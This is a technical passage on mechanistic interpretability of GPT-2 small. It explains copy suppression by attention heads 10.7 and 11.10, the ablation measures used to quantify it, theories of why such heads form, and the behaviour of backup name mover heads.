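Wang and colleagues found one clue that the negative name movers do something more general than lowering the scores of names. In a test on repeated random tokens, these heads lowered the logit of the token that came next in the repeat.

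### Copy suppression in three steps

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, looked at what head 10.7 does on ordinary web text and concluded that its main job has nothing to do with names in particular. They describe it in three steps:

1. Components in earlier layers predict, as the next token, one that has already appeared in the context.
2. The head attends from the current position back to that earlier appearance.
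3. The head writes to the output in a way that lowers the token's logit.

Their main example is the prompt "All's fair in love and". The earlier layers predict "love", a natural mistake because a word that has just appeared in a text is more likely than usual to appear again. At the position of "and", head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, and the model correctly continues with "war". McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report in *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a post that accompanies the paper, that ablating head 10.7 makes the model continue with "love". According to the post, head 11.10 also performs copy suppression, to a lesser extent.

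Web text has many similar cases. After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the mistaken continuation is "Adobe" and the right one is "passwords". The head lowers the score of whatever the earlier layers are about to copy, whether or not the copy is correct. This helps in cases like the Adobe sentence, but it hurts on IOI sentences, where the copied name is the right answer.

The same description covers the random sequences, where induction heads predict a token that is already in the context and a copy suppression head should therefore lower that token's score. Researchers at Anthropic had already noticed heads that do this, which McDougall and colleagues call anti-induction heads. Given "Barack Obama" earlier in a text and then "Barack" again, such a head attends to "Obama" and makes it less likely. When McDougall and colleagues scored the heads of GPT-2 small on how strongly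 they suppress the next token in repeated random sequences and the indirect object in IOI sentences, head 10.7 ranked first on both.

### Evidence from web text

An example like "love and war" shows that the head can behave this way, but not how often it does. McDougall and colleagues therefore used OpenWebText, an open replication of the web pages on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. They looked for the places where mean-ablating head 10.7 increased the model's loss and sampled from the 5% of completions where the head had the greatest effect. These accounted for half of all the loss reduction that the head provides. A completion counted as copy suppression if it met three conditions, one for each step:

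- Among the ten tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at the input to head 10.7, at least one had already appeared in the context.
- That token was among the two that head 10.7 attended to most.
- That token was among the ten whose logits head 10.7 lowered most.

They checked the first condition with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the network, as if the model ended there. All three conditions held in 80% of the sampled completions.

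This is a high share, since only ten of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary can meet the third condition. But the sample contains only the cases in which the head helped most, and the first condition is fairly easy to meet, because a model's top ten predictions often include a recent word from the text. So the 80% figure doesn't show what the head does in other cases. McDougall and colleagues tested this with a separate ablation over ordinary text and estimated that copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect.

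They also measured the routes through which the head affects the loss, and found that most of its effect is direct. The three-step explanation covers only this direct effect, since it ends with the head writing to the output. If 10.7 worked mainly by changing what later heads do, as the S-inhibition heads do, the explanation could be correct and still miss most of the head's role.

Up to half of head 10.7's indirect effect on loss runs through head 11.10, and copy suppression explains why. When 10.7 lowers a token's score, the prediction of that token is weaker by layer 11, so 11.10 has less to suppress. If an experimenter hides 10.7's output from 11.10 but leaves it in the final sum, both heads suppress the token at full strength and lower its score too far. When McDougall and colleagues cut all the indirect routes, the loss increased about twice as much as when they left the one through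 11.10 intact. It is unclear why leaving that route intact made little difference to a second measure, how far the model's output probabilities shift.

### What the head lowers

The head's behaviour on a sample of text could have some other cause, so McDougall and colleagues also tested its weights directly. This test needs a vector to represent each token in the head's input. They used the first MLP's output for that token, computed with the first layer's attention switched off to exclude information from other tokens. They call this the effective embedding, and used it in place of the token's ordinary embedding, the vector with which the model starts at that position.

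GPT-2 small seems to rely on this vector to identify tokens in later layers. When the researchers subtracted the original embedding from the stream just after the first MLP, the model's average loss over 3,000 documents improved slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. This also fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the first MLP is the only one whose removal on its own ruins the model's performance on the IOI task.

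Write e(*t*) for the effective embedding of token *t* and W_U for the matrix of unembedding directions. If the head put all its attention on *t*, its effect on the logits, apart from layer norm scaling, would be

change in logits = W_U × W_OV × e(*t*)

This is a list of about 50,000 numbers, one for each token's logit. If head 10.7 suppresses what it attends to, the entry for *t* should be among the most negative. That entry was among the ten most negative for 84.70% of the tokens in the vocabulary, and in the lowest 5% for 98.86%. A random ordering would put a token in the bottom ten about once in 5,000 tries.

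The test resembles Wang and colleagues' negative copy score but covers the whole vocabulary rather than only names. Both tests have the weakness of assuming that the head reads a position containing information about only one token. McDougall and colleagues checked this on OpenWebText by taking every pair of positions where head 10.7 directed more than 10% of its attention from one to the other. In 78.24% of these pairs, the attended token was among the ten whose scores the head's output lowered most. The weights therefore predict the head's behaviour on real text rather well.

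Many of the exceptions are function words. The tokens that head 10.7 suppresses least include "of", "that", "their", "the" and "to". This limits the harm to the model's predictions, because these words recur in nearly every sentence and a model that avoided repeating them would write unnatural English.

The head also often suppresses a close relative of the token it attends to more than the token itself. In 42% of the pairs, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed but was not the most suppressed one. In nine out of ten of these cases, the most suppressed token was a close relative, such as the singular of a plural, another form of the same verb, or the same word with a capital letter or a space in front. After a phrase about "America's private prisons", for example, 10.7 attends to "prisons" and suppresses "prison". This is partly because related words have similar vectors, but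 McDougall and colleagues found that the similarity (0.52 on average, where 1 means the same direction) was too weak to explain all of it. They suggest "semantic copy suppression" as a better name.

### What the head attends to

The second step of copy suppression is a claim about the QK circuit. The head should attend to a token when the model is predicting that token, so the relevant query is a stream that contains a prediction. The simplest such stream is just the unembedding direction of one token, u(*p*), where *p* is the token that the model predicts. The attention score that a context token *t* would then receive is

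score = u(*p*) · W_QK · e(*t*)

McDougall and colleagues computed this score for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of predicted tokens, the context token with the highest score was the predicted token itself. If the model predicts "love", for example, "love" in the context would attract more of the head's attention than any other token in the vocabulary.

A head could pass the test without responding to predictions if its QK circuit simply matched similar vectors, as duplicate token heads do. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for embeddings and unembeddings, so the vector that represents "the next token is love" also represents "this token is love" at the start of the network.

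In the prompt "All's fair in love and", the current token is "and". A matching head would attend from it to an earlier "and", if there were one, while a copy suppression head would attend to "love".

To tell them apart, the researchers repeated the computation with effective embeddings on both sides, so that the query represented the current token instead of a predicted one. A head that merely matches similar vectors should do at least as well on this version. For head 10.7, the matching token ranked much lower than before. Duplicate token head 3.0, by contrast, matched tokens much better when the query was an effective embedding. The name movers did badly on every version, with a median rank of 561 at best. This makes sense because their attention on IOI sentences depends on signals from the S-inhibition heads rather than on a prediction of the name.

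On real text, head 10.7's attention depends on much that the QK test leaves out. McDougall and colleagues took completions where the head was most useful and the two tokens it attended to most in each. When they kept only the part of the head's input at those tokens that lay along the effective embedding, its attention to them typically fell by 0.09, from an average of 0.21. It still fell by 0.06 when they instead used a vector from a run in which each position could attend only to itself and to the start of the text. Keeping only the part of the query input along the predicted token's unembedding direction also caused large drops in many cases.

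So something else in the stream, outside the unembedding direction, helps the head find the token. The researchers don't know what it represents. In the accompanying post, they say they were long convinced that the unembedding direction was the query's main input, because they had only run experiments that made it look that way. They call their poor understanding of this input the project's main limitation. The evidence for the first step of the account therefore shows when the head acts more clearly than which vector it reads.

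### How the negative heads depend on the name movers

On an IOI sentence, copy suppression would go like this. Name movers 9.6 and 9.9 write Mary into the stream at END. Head 10.7 computes its query from that stream one layer later, attends back to Mary and lowers the name's logit. Head 11.10 does the same in the last layer, where it can also respond to name mover 10.0. (Head 10.0 can't affect 10.7, because heads in the same layer all read the stream before any of them has written to it.)

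If this is right, the negative heads should lose their preference for Mary when they no longer receive the name movers' prediction. McDougall and colleagues tested this by changing only what the negative heads receive from the name movers. They replaced it with the name movers' output on a sentence with three unrelated names. They then measured the attention to IO minus the attention to S1. The difference averaged 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10, so both heads attended to the two names about equally.

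The S-inhibition heads also write at END, in layers 7 and 8, and this experiment left their output in the negative heads' input. In principle, 10.7 could have used that signal to attend less to John, as the name movers do. The result suggests that this effect is small at most, although it might account for the remaining 0.08. The negative heads apparently attend to Mary because the name movers have already selected her name.

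Wang and colleagues had seen a sign of this dependence a year earlier. When they knocked out all three name movers, the negative heads lowered Mary's score less, and head 10.7 had a slightly positive effect on the logit difference. They had no explanation at the time, but one would expect this from copy suppression, since there is little left to suppress once nothing predicts the name. This change in the negative heads is one of the ways the model compensates for the missing name movers.

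McDougall and colleagues also strengthened the prediction by adding multiples of head 9.9's output to the stream from which the negative heads compute their queries. The heads' attention to Mary rose with the amount added. It also rose when the researchers added only the part of that output along Mary's unembedding direction, so a stronger prediction of a name is enough to increase the heads' attention to that name.

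However, the unknown part of the query also matters on this task. The researchers split head 10.7's preference for IO over S1 into contributions from each earlier component. As the account implies, the largest came from name movers 9.6 and 9.9 on the query side and from the first MLP on the key side. They then divided each name mover's contribution into the part along Mary's unembedding direction and the remainder, which was slightly larger for both heads. The replacement experiment doesn't depend on this split because it changed the name movers' entire output, so the evidence that the negative heads follow the name movers is stronger than the evidence for how they do so.

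### Predictions that aren't names

If these heads respond to predictions in general, they should also lower the score of a correct answer that isn't a name. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested this with prompts that make a false statement and then repeat it without the last word, such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". GPT-2 small normally repeats the false answer and gave the true one on only 412 of 10,000 prompts.

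The researchers multiplied the attention from heads 10.7 and 11.10 to the stated answer. The model gave the true answer on 5,032 prompts with a factor of 5 and on 5,274 with a factor of 10. Ortu and colleagues, who first ran this experiment, had called the two heads "factual recall heads" and proposed that they suppress the copying of false statements.

Copy suppression would produce the same improvement, so Campregher and colleagues changed the first sentence to a true one. A head that suppressed only falsehoods would then have no effect. But the share of correct answers fell steadily as they strengthened the heads, to less than 90% with a factor of 5 and less than 70% with a factor of 10, because the heads lowered the score of the stated answer even when it was true.

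Another of their results suggests that the heads don't supply the true answer either. With a factor of 10 on the original prompts, GPT-2 small gave the true answer 71% of the time when it was part of the subject's name, but only 23% otherwise. Lowering one candidate's score lets the model output the next candidate, which is often the true answer only when the prompt contains a hint.

These interventions are somewhat artificial, since a head's attention weights normally add up to 1 and multiplying one of them by ten can take it far above 1. As a control, the researchers instead strengthened randomly chosen heads in the same layers, and the model still mostly repeated the false answers at factors of up to 10. The effect therefore seems specific to the original heads, though its size is weak evidence of how strongly they normally act.

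### Why "subject suppression" is the wrong description

GPT-5 mistakenly called head 10.7, a negative name mover, a "subject suppressor". The mistake is understandable, because the model must reject John to answer correctly, the circuit contains "S-inhibition" heads, and a head that writes negatively sounds like one that rejects the wrong name. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) also describes the GPT-2 small circuit as having heads that suppress the repeated subject. This could pass as a loose description of the S-inhibition heads, but it is false of the negative name movers.

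In Pythia, a family of open language models, Dahiya and Blondin found heads that do lower the subject's logit. In the version with 160 million parameters, head 8.9 puts 93% of its attention from END on the second "John" and strongly lowers that name's logit. When they replaced the head's output with an average, the logit difference fell by 2.66.

| Heads | Main attention from END | What they write | Logit difference without them |
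|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small | S2 (John) | A signal that steers the name movers away from John | Lower |
| Heads 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 small | IO (Mary) | A lower logit for Mary | Higher |
| Head 8.9 in Pythia 160M | S2 (John) | A lower logit for John | Lower |

The last column is the easiest way to tell them apart. Head 9.7, one of the backup name movers, may be the closest GPT-2 small has to a head that suppresses the subject. Wang and colleagues' appendix says that it attends to S2 and writes negatively, although their main text seems to describe the same head as copying S2.

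"Indirect object suppression" wouldn't be accurate either, except for ordinary IOI sentences. The negative heads attend to Mary because the name movers predict Mary. If an experimenter inverts the S-inhibition signals, the name movers copy John, and copy suppression implies that heads 10.7 and 11.10 should attend to John and lower John's logit instead.

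## How much of head 10.7 copy suppression explains

Copy suppression explains 76.9% of head 10.7's effect on GPT-2 small's predictions over ordinary web text, by the measure McDougall and colleagues chose. They believe this is the most comprehensive account of any component in a language model. The figure is good evidence about what the head writes but much weaker evidence about how it finds the token to suppress. Other reasonable tests of the same account give results from 25% to 82%.

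### An ablation that keeps only copy suppression

McDougall and colleagues removed everything from head 10.7's output except the effect of the proposed mechanism, copy suppression, whereas an ordinary ablation removes the whole output. They then measured how much the model's predictions changed. If copy suppression were all the head does, the predictions would stay the same.

The method, which they call copy suppression-preserving ablation, starts from the fact that a head's output is a sum of vectors, one for each token it can attend to, weighted by attention. It restricts this sum in two ways:

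1. The OV part projects each token's vector onto that token's own unembedding direction and keeps the result only if it is negative, so that it lowers the token's logit. Averages replace the rest.
2. The QK part ranks the tokens in the context by how strongly the model already predicts each of them as the next token, as measured by the logit lens. It keeps the vectors from the top 5% and replaces the others with averages.

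In "All's fair in love and", the QK part of the ablation keeps the vector from "love", and the OV part keeps only the component of that vector that lowers the logit of "love". If the head also raised the logit of "war" directly, the ablation would delete that contribution.

To compare predictions, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, written *D*, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For each possible next token, one takes the logarithm of its ordinary probability divided by its probability after the ablation. *D* is the average of these logarithms, weighted by the ordinary probabilities, and it is zero when the two sets are identical. The researchers averaged *D* over OpenWebText and compared the result with the average *D* from mean-ablating the head's direct effect:

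effect explained = 1 − *D*(kept mechanism) / *D*(mean ablation)

A score of 100% means that the kept mechanism reproduces the ordinary predictions exactly, and 0% means that keeping it is no better than removing the head. The following case shows the calculation, with invented probabilities:

| Invented run on "All's fair in love and" | "love" | "war" | All other tokens | *D* from the ordinary run |
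|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Head mean-ablated | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.0915 |
| Only copy suppression kept | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.0170 |

For the mean ablation, *D* = 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.40) + 0.60 × ln(0.60/0.45) + 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.15) = 0.0915. The share of the effect explained is 1 − 0.0170/0.0915, or about 81%.

On real text, the full ablation scored 76.9%, the OV part alone 81.1%, and the QK part alone 95.2%. The OV part alone falls much further short of 100% than the QK part alone, so most of what the full ablation loses is something the head writes other than a lower score for the attended token.

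The researchers also sorted the completions into 100 groups by how much mean ablation changed the prediction. Copy suppression explained the head best where ablation changed the prediction most, accounting for 88.1% of the head's effect in the most affected group.

The QK part of the ablation is less strict than its score of 95.2% suggests. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the top 5% is still 50 tokens, and the ablation uses the head's real attention weights for all of them. The score shows that the tokens that matter are among those the model already predicts, but not how the head picks them out or how strongly it will act on them. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say precisely when, or how much, the head suppresses.

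### What the percentage measures

The 76.9% score is based on KL divergence, and *D* grows roughly with the square of a small change in logits, so the score is not the share of the head's output that copy suppression reproduces. In the invented case, removing the head raises the logit of "love" relative to "war" by 0.98. With only copy suppression kept, the logit is still 0.44 too high. The mechanism therefore misses 45% of the change but scores 81%, because 0.45 squared is about 0.20. The score behaves like a share of variance explained. As a rough guide, 76.9% is compatible with errors about 48% as large as the head's own effect, since 0.48 squared is 0.23.

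The researchers also measured the effect on loss, which depends only on the token that actually came next. The result depends on whether errors in opposite directions are allowed to cancel. If the loss with only the kept mechanism is 0.1 too high on one completion and 0.1 too low on the next, the net error is zero but the average absolute error is 0.1. Copy suppression explained 82% of the net effect on loss but only 45% of the absolute change.

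Cancellation matters a lot for head 10.7 because its direct effect worsens the prediction on almost as many completions as it improves. But most heads in the last three layers also have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of completions, and heads 8.10 and 9.5 have one on more than half, even though their average effect is beneficial.

McDougall and colleagues attribute the low absolute figure mainly to the many completions on which the head does little. In the group where removing the head changed the loss most, copy suppression explained 73.3% of the absolute change. They also point to cases where the correct token is very unlikely. If the head halves a probability of 0.01%, the loss rises by 0.69 but the KL divergence hardly changes. The QK part discards such effects because it keeps only strongly predicted tokens. The squared scale of KL divergence probably also explains some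 of the gap, since an error of 48% would score 52% without the squaring.

Copy suppression explains most of head 10.7's average benefit to the model and most of its large effects, but less than half of its token-by-token effect on the loss. It therefore explains fairly well why the head is useful, but isn't enough to predict the head's effect on a given word.

The score should also be low for heads that don't suppress copying. McDougall and colleagues applied the ablation to every head in layers 9 to 11. Head 10.7 scored highest, but the QK and OV ablations also recovered more than 50% for many other heads. This might happen with the QK part because a head that copies names also tends to attend to tokens that the model already predicts. Head 10.7's score of 76.9% should therefore be compared with the scores of other late heads rather than with zero. A score of 60% would be poor evidence that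 a head suppresses copying, and the case for head 10.7 depends on the separate tests of its weights as well as on this percentage.

### Related words and function words

Some of the missing effect is probably semantic copy suppression. The OV part keeps only what the head writes along the attended token's own direction, but head 10.7 often suppresses another form of the same word more than the attended token itself. This can also happen when the attended token is a fragment of a word. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Berkeley" into "Ber" and "keley" when no space precedes it, and in one text the head attended to "keley" and suppressed the single token for the whole word.

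The ablation counts part of this behaviour as unexplained. The vectors of such related tokens have an average similarity of 0.52, so a push against "prisons" lowers "prison" by roughly half as much if the two vectors are about equally long. The OV part of the ablation deletes any further effect the head has on "prison". Keeping the directions of related tokens too would presumably raise the score, but it would also make the claim looser and so easier to satisfy.

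It is still unclear what the head treats as related. A commenter on the post by McDougall and colleagues suggested that each token has several senses and that the head may compare only some of them. The commenter proposed using sparse autoencoders to find which features the head's queries and keys ignore, and whether the features that attract its attention are the ones it then suppresses. For example, a head could match two words because both concern California, then lower the scores of words about the whole West Coast.

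Even under a looser criterion than being among the ten most suppressed tokens, 3,724 tokens (about 7% of the vocabulary) escape suppression. Function words such as "of" and "the" are the clearest cases, and a random sample of the rest included "plainly", "utterly" and "Before" but few nouns. The rule "suppress a predicted token that has already appeared" is therefore too broad, and the account by itself doesn't determine which words are exempt.

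### How the head finds its target

For a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues recomputed the head's attention instead of taking it from the ordinary run. To compute the attention to a context token such as "love", they used just the part of the query input along the unembedding direction of "love". The head could therefore respond only to how strongly the residual stream predicted that token. They left the head's OV circuit unchanged, so any shortfall had to come from attention.

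This version explained only 25%. The QK part of the earlier ablation had scored 95.2%, so predictions of tokens are useful for identifying which tokens can matter, but they don't reliably show how much attention each one receives. The simplified head often failed on capitalised words. The real head attended most to a capitalised word about nine times as often as the simplified head did.

The researchers then let the query use the directions of all related tokens, and fitted a multiplier and an offset for each token in the vocabulary, using separate text from the text on which they tested the result. This raised the figure to 61%. However, the improvement required about 100,000 fitted numbers, which record which tokens the head favours but don't explain why.

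McDougall and colleagues draw two different conclusions from this experiment. They write that it clearly shows the head has other important functions, but also that the worst failures look like copy suppression that their simplified query failed to detect. In 57 of 6,000 cases, the adjusted version was still far from the model's ordinary prediction, and in 39 of these the head had attended most to a capitalised word. That favours the second conclusion, at least for the large failures, but it doesn't show what the head does in the many cases where its effect is smaller.

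The missing information must be in the part of the query input perpendicular to the unembedding direction. If this part served a separate purpose, the head should sometimes attend to a token because of the perpendicular part alone. In those cases, keeping only the part along the unembedding direction would destroy the attention, and keeping only the perpendicular part would preserve it. The researchers made both changes on completions where the head had its most important effects and found few such cases; the two parts tended to matter for the same tokens. This is some evidence that the perpendicular part is another signal for copy suppression, although the sample favoured completions on which copy suppression was already common.

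A newer method might help identify that signal. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) used singular value decomposition, as Merullo and colleagues did for S-inhibition heads, to examine how many directions account for a GPT-2 head's attention. Averaged over 128 IOI prompts, a few directions were enough for most heads. Applying the method to head 10.7 on web text could show whether the unexplained part of the query is one more signal or many small ones.

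### Whether the head has one main role

McDougall and colleagues describe head 10.7 as having one main role across GPT-2 small's whole training distribution. This would make it unusual among the model's 144 heads. Kissane and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to inspect the ten features most closely associated with each head, and estimated that at least 90% of heads have several unrelated roles.

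The two claims are compatible even if head 10.7 belongs to that 90%. Kissane and colleagues counted roles without measuring how much each contributes to the output, so a head could have an unrelated feature among its top ten and still do mostly one thing. The phrase "one main role" allows for this. The abstract of the copy suppression paper also uses the phrase "the complete role", which would be justified only by a figure well above 76.9%.

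*Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* also provides some independent support. Its autoencoders found a family of "suppression features", which lower the prediction of a token from earlier in the text. Autoencoders learn to reconstruct activations without any hypothesis about a particular head, so they could easily have split this behaviour into pieces that didn't look like copy suppression.

### Why such heads form

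A head may start to form for one reason during training and end up reducing the loss mainly in another way. For instance, head 10.7 could have started suppressing related words long after it began to suppress copies. McDougall and colleagues set out to explain what the head does in the finished model. They offered three speculative theories of its origin, and in the version published in November 2024 they still say that they don't know why these heads form.

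#### Overconfidence

The theory that negative heads prevent overconfidence is the closest to Wang and colleagues' guess about hedging. Confident mistakes raise the loss so much that training should favor a component that weakens the model's most confident predictions.

Head 10.7 makes the model less confident. The researchers measured the entropy of the model's predictions with and without each head's direct contribution to the logits. Entropy is higher when the model spreads its probability over more tokens. Most heads lowered it. Head 10.7 stood out for raising it, and heads 11.10 and 8.10 also raised it noticeably. Head 8.10 is one of the S-inhibition heads on IOI sentences, but that label doesn't indicate how it affects confidence in general.

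They also measured calibration. A model is well calibrated if the tokens it gives a 70% probability are correct about 70% of the time. Their overconfidence score is 0 for perfect calibration and 1 for a model that is always certain. Again, most heads increased overconfidence, while 10.7, 11.10 and 8.10 reduced it.

One sentence in the paper conflicts with this. It states that removing the direct effect of head 10.7 pushes the model from overconfident to underconfident, but removing a head that reduces overconfidence should make the model more overconfident. The entropy result agrees with the head-by-head measurements, so the sentence probably has the direction backwards.

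Even if the head improves calibration, this could be a side effect, as McDougall and colleagues point out. Any head that lowers the scores of likely tokens will tend to spread the probability out. The model also has less targeted ways to control its confidence. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes neurons that change the entropy of the prediction by changing the scale in the final layer norm, though it warns that the true mechanism may be more complicated. These neurons don't need to look back at the text for a particular word. If head 10.7 only served to reduce overconfidence, it would be odd for it to depend so heavily on tokens in the context.

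Perhaps copied tokens are simply the ones about which GPT-2 is most often overconfident, in which case the theory is hard to tell apart from the next one. Some evidence from other parts of the model links copying to confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) forced head 5.1, an induction head in GPT-2 small, to attend only to the first token, which effectively switches it off. The average activity of a confidence-regulating neuron in the last layer fell significantly.

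#### Naive copying

Words tend to recur in a text, so early components could learn to copy them indiscriminately, and a later head could then form to correct the excess. The clearest example is "All's fair in love and", where naive copying would predict a second "love". The theory also explains the exceptions, because an earlier "of" is weak evidence that the next word will be "of", so there is no naive copying of it to correct.

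Examples like this come from the finished model, however, while the theory is about the order in which behaviors develop during training. McDougall and colleagues suggested checking whether negative heads emerge at the same time as copying by other heads. Dahiya and Blondin found that copying comes before suppression in Pythia models on the IOI task, which fits the theory. But the suppressing head they followed lowers the repeated subject's score and isn't a counterpart of head 10.7. The theory also doesn't explain why training added a second component to oppose the copying heads when it could have weakened them.

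*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) found a head in a small list-sorting model that attends to the same tokens as a copying head and suppresses them. This head can't read the copying head's output, so it can't be responding to an error detected there. It slightly adjusts the effect of the dominant copying head. The paper notes that this partly disagrees with one of the hypotheses about GPT-2, and the finding fits calibration better than correction. But copy suppression, as McDougall and colleagues define it, begins with reading an earlier prediction. This head doesn't do that, so its resemblance to head 10.7 may be superficial.

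#### Tied embeddings

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embeddings and unembeddings, so the embedding of the current token also acts as a prediction that the same token will come next. For example, the embedding of "love" acts as a prediction of a second "love". A negative head could form to cancel this prediction.

The strongest negative heads that McDougall and colleagues found were in GPT-2 small and Stanford's GPT-2 models, all of which tie the embedding and unembedding matrices. They also found weaker ones in Pythia models, which don't tie them. Tied embeddings could therefore help explain why the heads are so strong in GPT-2, but they aren't necessary for the heads to exist. Dropout, the practice of randomly switching off parts of a network during training, isn't necessary either, because the Pythia models were trained without it.

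This theory predicts that early in training, a negative head attends mostly from a token to itself, since the current token is the one whose score it has to lower. The finished head 10.7 attends further back, from "and" to "love". This doesn't rule the theory out, because the head could have started by cancelling the current token and later extended this to other predicted tokens. Checkpoints from when the head was forming would show whether it did.

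The exempt function words don't help to choose between the theories. They tend to have shorter unembedding vectors in GPT-2 small, which would make the model less likely to predict them overconfidently or repeat them by accident. There is also little reason to copy them.

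## Backup name movers, the heads that matter once the name movers are removed

A backup name mover favours Mary over John at the output once an experimenter has removed the three name movers. Wang and colleagues found eight such heads in GPT-2 small while checking whether they had missed any name movers, since most classes in their circuit contain several heads that do much the same thing. They knocked out heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 together and were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%.

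They then repeated the path patching search for heads that act on the logits, this time with the name movers removed. Heads that had favoured Mary only slightly in the intact model now contributed the most. The negative name movers also suppressed Mary less, which helped keep the logit difference up.

### The choice of eight heads

The search measures an effect for every head, so the researchers had to choose a cutoff. They kept the heads that favoured Mary by more than 2% and didn't already belong to another class, which excluded some S-inhibition heads that also had a positive effect. They call the choice arbitrary and report that the exact selection makes little difference to how the circuit behaves. Wang and colleagues' abstract on the conference's website counts 28 heads in the circuit instead of 26, so the membership of some class probably changed between versions.

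Neither condition requires a head's effect to grow when the name movers are removed. A head with the same modest effect before and after the removal would therefore pass the test, even though a backup name mover, by definition, acts as a name mover only after the removal.

Removing 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 can't change what backup heads 9.0 and 9.7 read, because a head can't affect others in its own layer or an earlier one. These two heads write the same vectors at END with or without the name movers, and only the later MLPs and the final layer norm can change how those vectors affect the logits. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), which intervenes on 9.6 and 9.9 at several strengths, leaves 9.0 and 9.7 out of its comparison because the intervention can't affect them. The four backup heads in layer 10 can respond to the loss of 9.6 and 9.9 but not of 10.0, and only 11.2 and 11.9 can respond to the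 loss of all three.

### How the eight heads differ

Wang and colleagues also found that the eight heads behave in four different ways before the name movers are removed. The last column of the table shows how much each head matters after the removal, when the circuit is run in isolation.

| Head | Behaviour in the intact model | Name movers it can respond to | Fall in logit difference when removed |
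|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Resembles a name mover | 9.6, 9.9 | 0.23 |
| 10.6 | Resembles a name mover | 9.6, 9.9 | 0.23 |
| 10.2 | Attends equally to IO and S1 and copies both | 9.6, 9.9 | 0.16 |
| 10.1 | Resembles a name mover | 9.6, 9.9 | 0.12 |
| 11.2 | Attends more to S1 and copies it | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 0.42 |
| 9.7 | Attends to S2 | None | 0.14 |
| 11.9 | Attends equally to IO and S1 and copies both | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 0.04 |
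| 9.0 | Resembles a name mover | None | 0.04 |

Without its three name movers, the isolated circuit had a logit difference of 2.11. The researchers then removed the first six heads one by one, in the table's order, which lowered the difference to 0.81. They tested 11.9 and 9.0 separately, with the negative heads also removed.

How closely a head resembles a name mover is a poor guide to how much it matters. Head 9.0 resembles one, but removing it lowers the logit difference by only 0.04, about 1% of the full model's value. Head 11.2 copies the wrong name in the intact model, yet removing it has the largest effect of the eight heads. Part of this effect may come from the order of removal, since 11.2 receives the output of layer 10 and may also have been responding to the loss of the four backup heads there.

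Head 11.2 must change its behaviour a lot when the name movers are removed. If it still copied John, removing it too would raise the logit difference, but the difference falls by 0.42. The head also had to favour Mary after the name movers were removed to pass the selection test.

The same reasoning suggests that head 9.7 probably lowers John's logit, as the paper's appendix implies, rather than copying John, as the main text implies. The head writes the same vector before and after the removal, and afterwards it favours Mary over John. A head that attends to John can most easily do this by lowering John's logit. If so, 9.7 suppresses the subject before the removal too, and its contribution is just easier to see once the larger ones are gone.

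### A label that depends on an intervention

"Name mover" and "negative name mover" describe what a head does in the intact model. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) used the heads' weights, rather than their behaviour on IOI sentences, to classify all three name movers as heads that copy names and both negative name movers as heads that suppress them.

"Backup" describes what a head would do if an experimenter removed certain other heads. The label needs to specify which heads were removed, because a head could compensate for the name movers but not for the induction heads. A head's weights can show that it would copy the name Mary if it attended to it, but that doesn't establish that its contribution would grow if head 9.9 were removed.

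The label "backup name mover" fits all eight heads only if it is defined loosely. All eight favour Mary over John after the removal, because Wang and colleagues selected them for this. If "backup" also means that a head starts or increases this contribution in response to the removal, 11.2 fits well but 9.0 and 9.7 don't. If "name mover" means copying the indirect object, 9.7 probably doesn't fit that part of the label either.

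Later studies often treat the eight backup name movers as a unit. *ObserverBench* (2026), which tests how well one can predict the effects of interventions, uses the original list and removes each class of heads as a whole. It reports that this reproduces the known backup behaviour. This result is evidence about the group, and it would be much the same if two or three of the eight heads contributed nothing.

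### Conditional co-ablation

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turned the stronger meaning of "backup" into a measurement. Their method, which they abbreviate to CoAx, looks for heads whose effect on the output grows when a given set of other heads is missing. For each candidate head it goes like this:

1. Remove the candidate from the intact model and record how all the logits change.
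2. Remove the name movers and take the resulting logits as a new reference.
3. Remove the candidate as well, and record how the logits change from that reference.
4. Subtract the size of the change in step 1 from the size of the change in step 3.

As a formula,

score = *E*(change without the name movers) − *E*(change in the intact model)

Here *E* is the variance of the change in the logits across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its ordinary probability, averaged over the prompts. A change that adds the same amount to every logit has zero variance and doesn't affect the probabilities. For small changes, the KL divergence is approximately half this variance.

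Suppose, with invented numbers, the intact model gives Mary 80%, John 20% and everything else almost nothing. If removing a head from the intact model lowers Mary's logit by 0.1, *E* is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.0016. If removing it after the name movers are gone lowers her logit by 0.5, *E* is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.04. The score is the difference, 0.0384.

The method doesn't require specifying which name is correct, so it can be used on tasks without an obvious right answer. However, it gives a head the same score for raising Mary's logit by 0.5 as for lowering it by 0.5. A high score therefore shows that a head has become more influential, but showing that it moves names requires other evidence.

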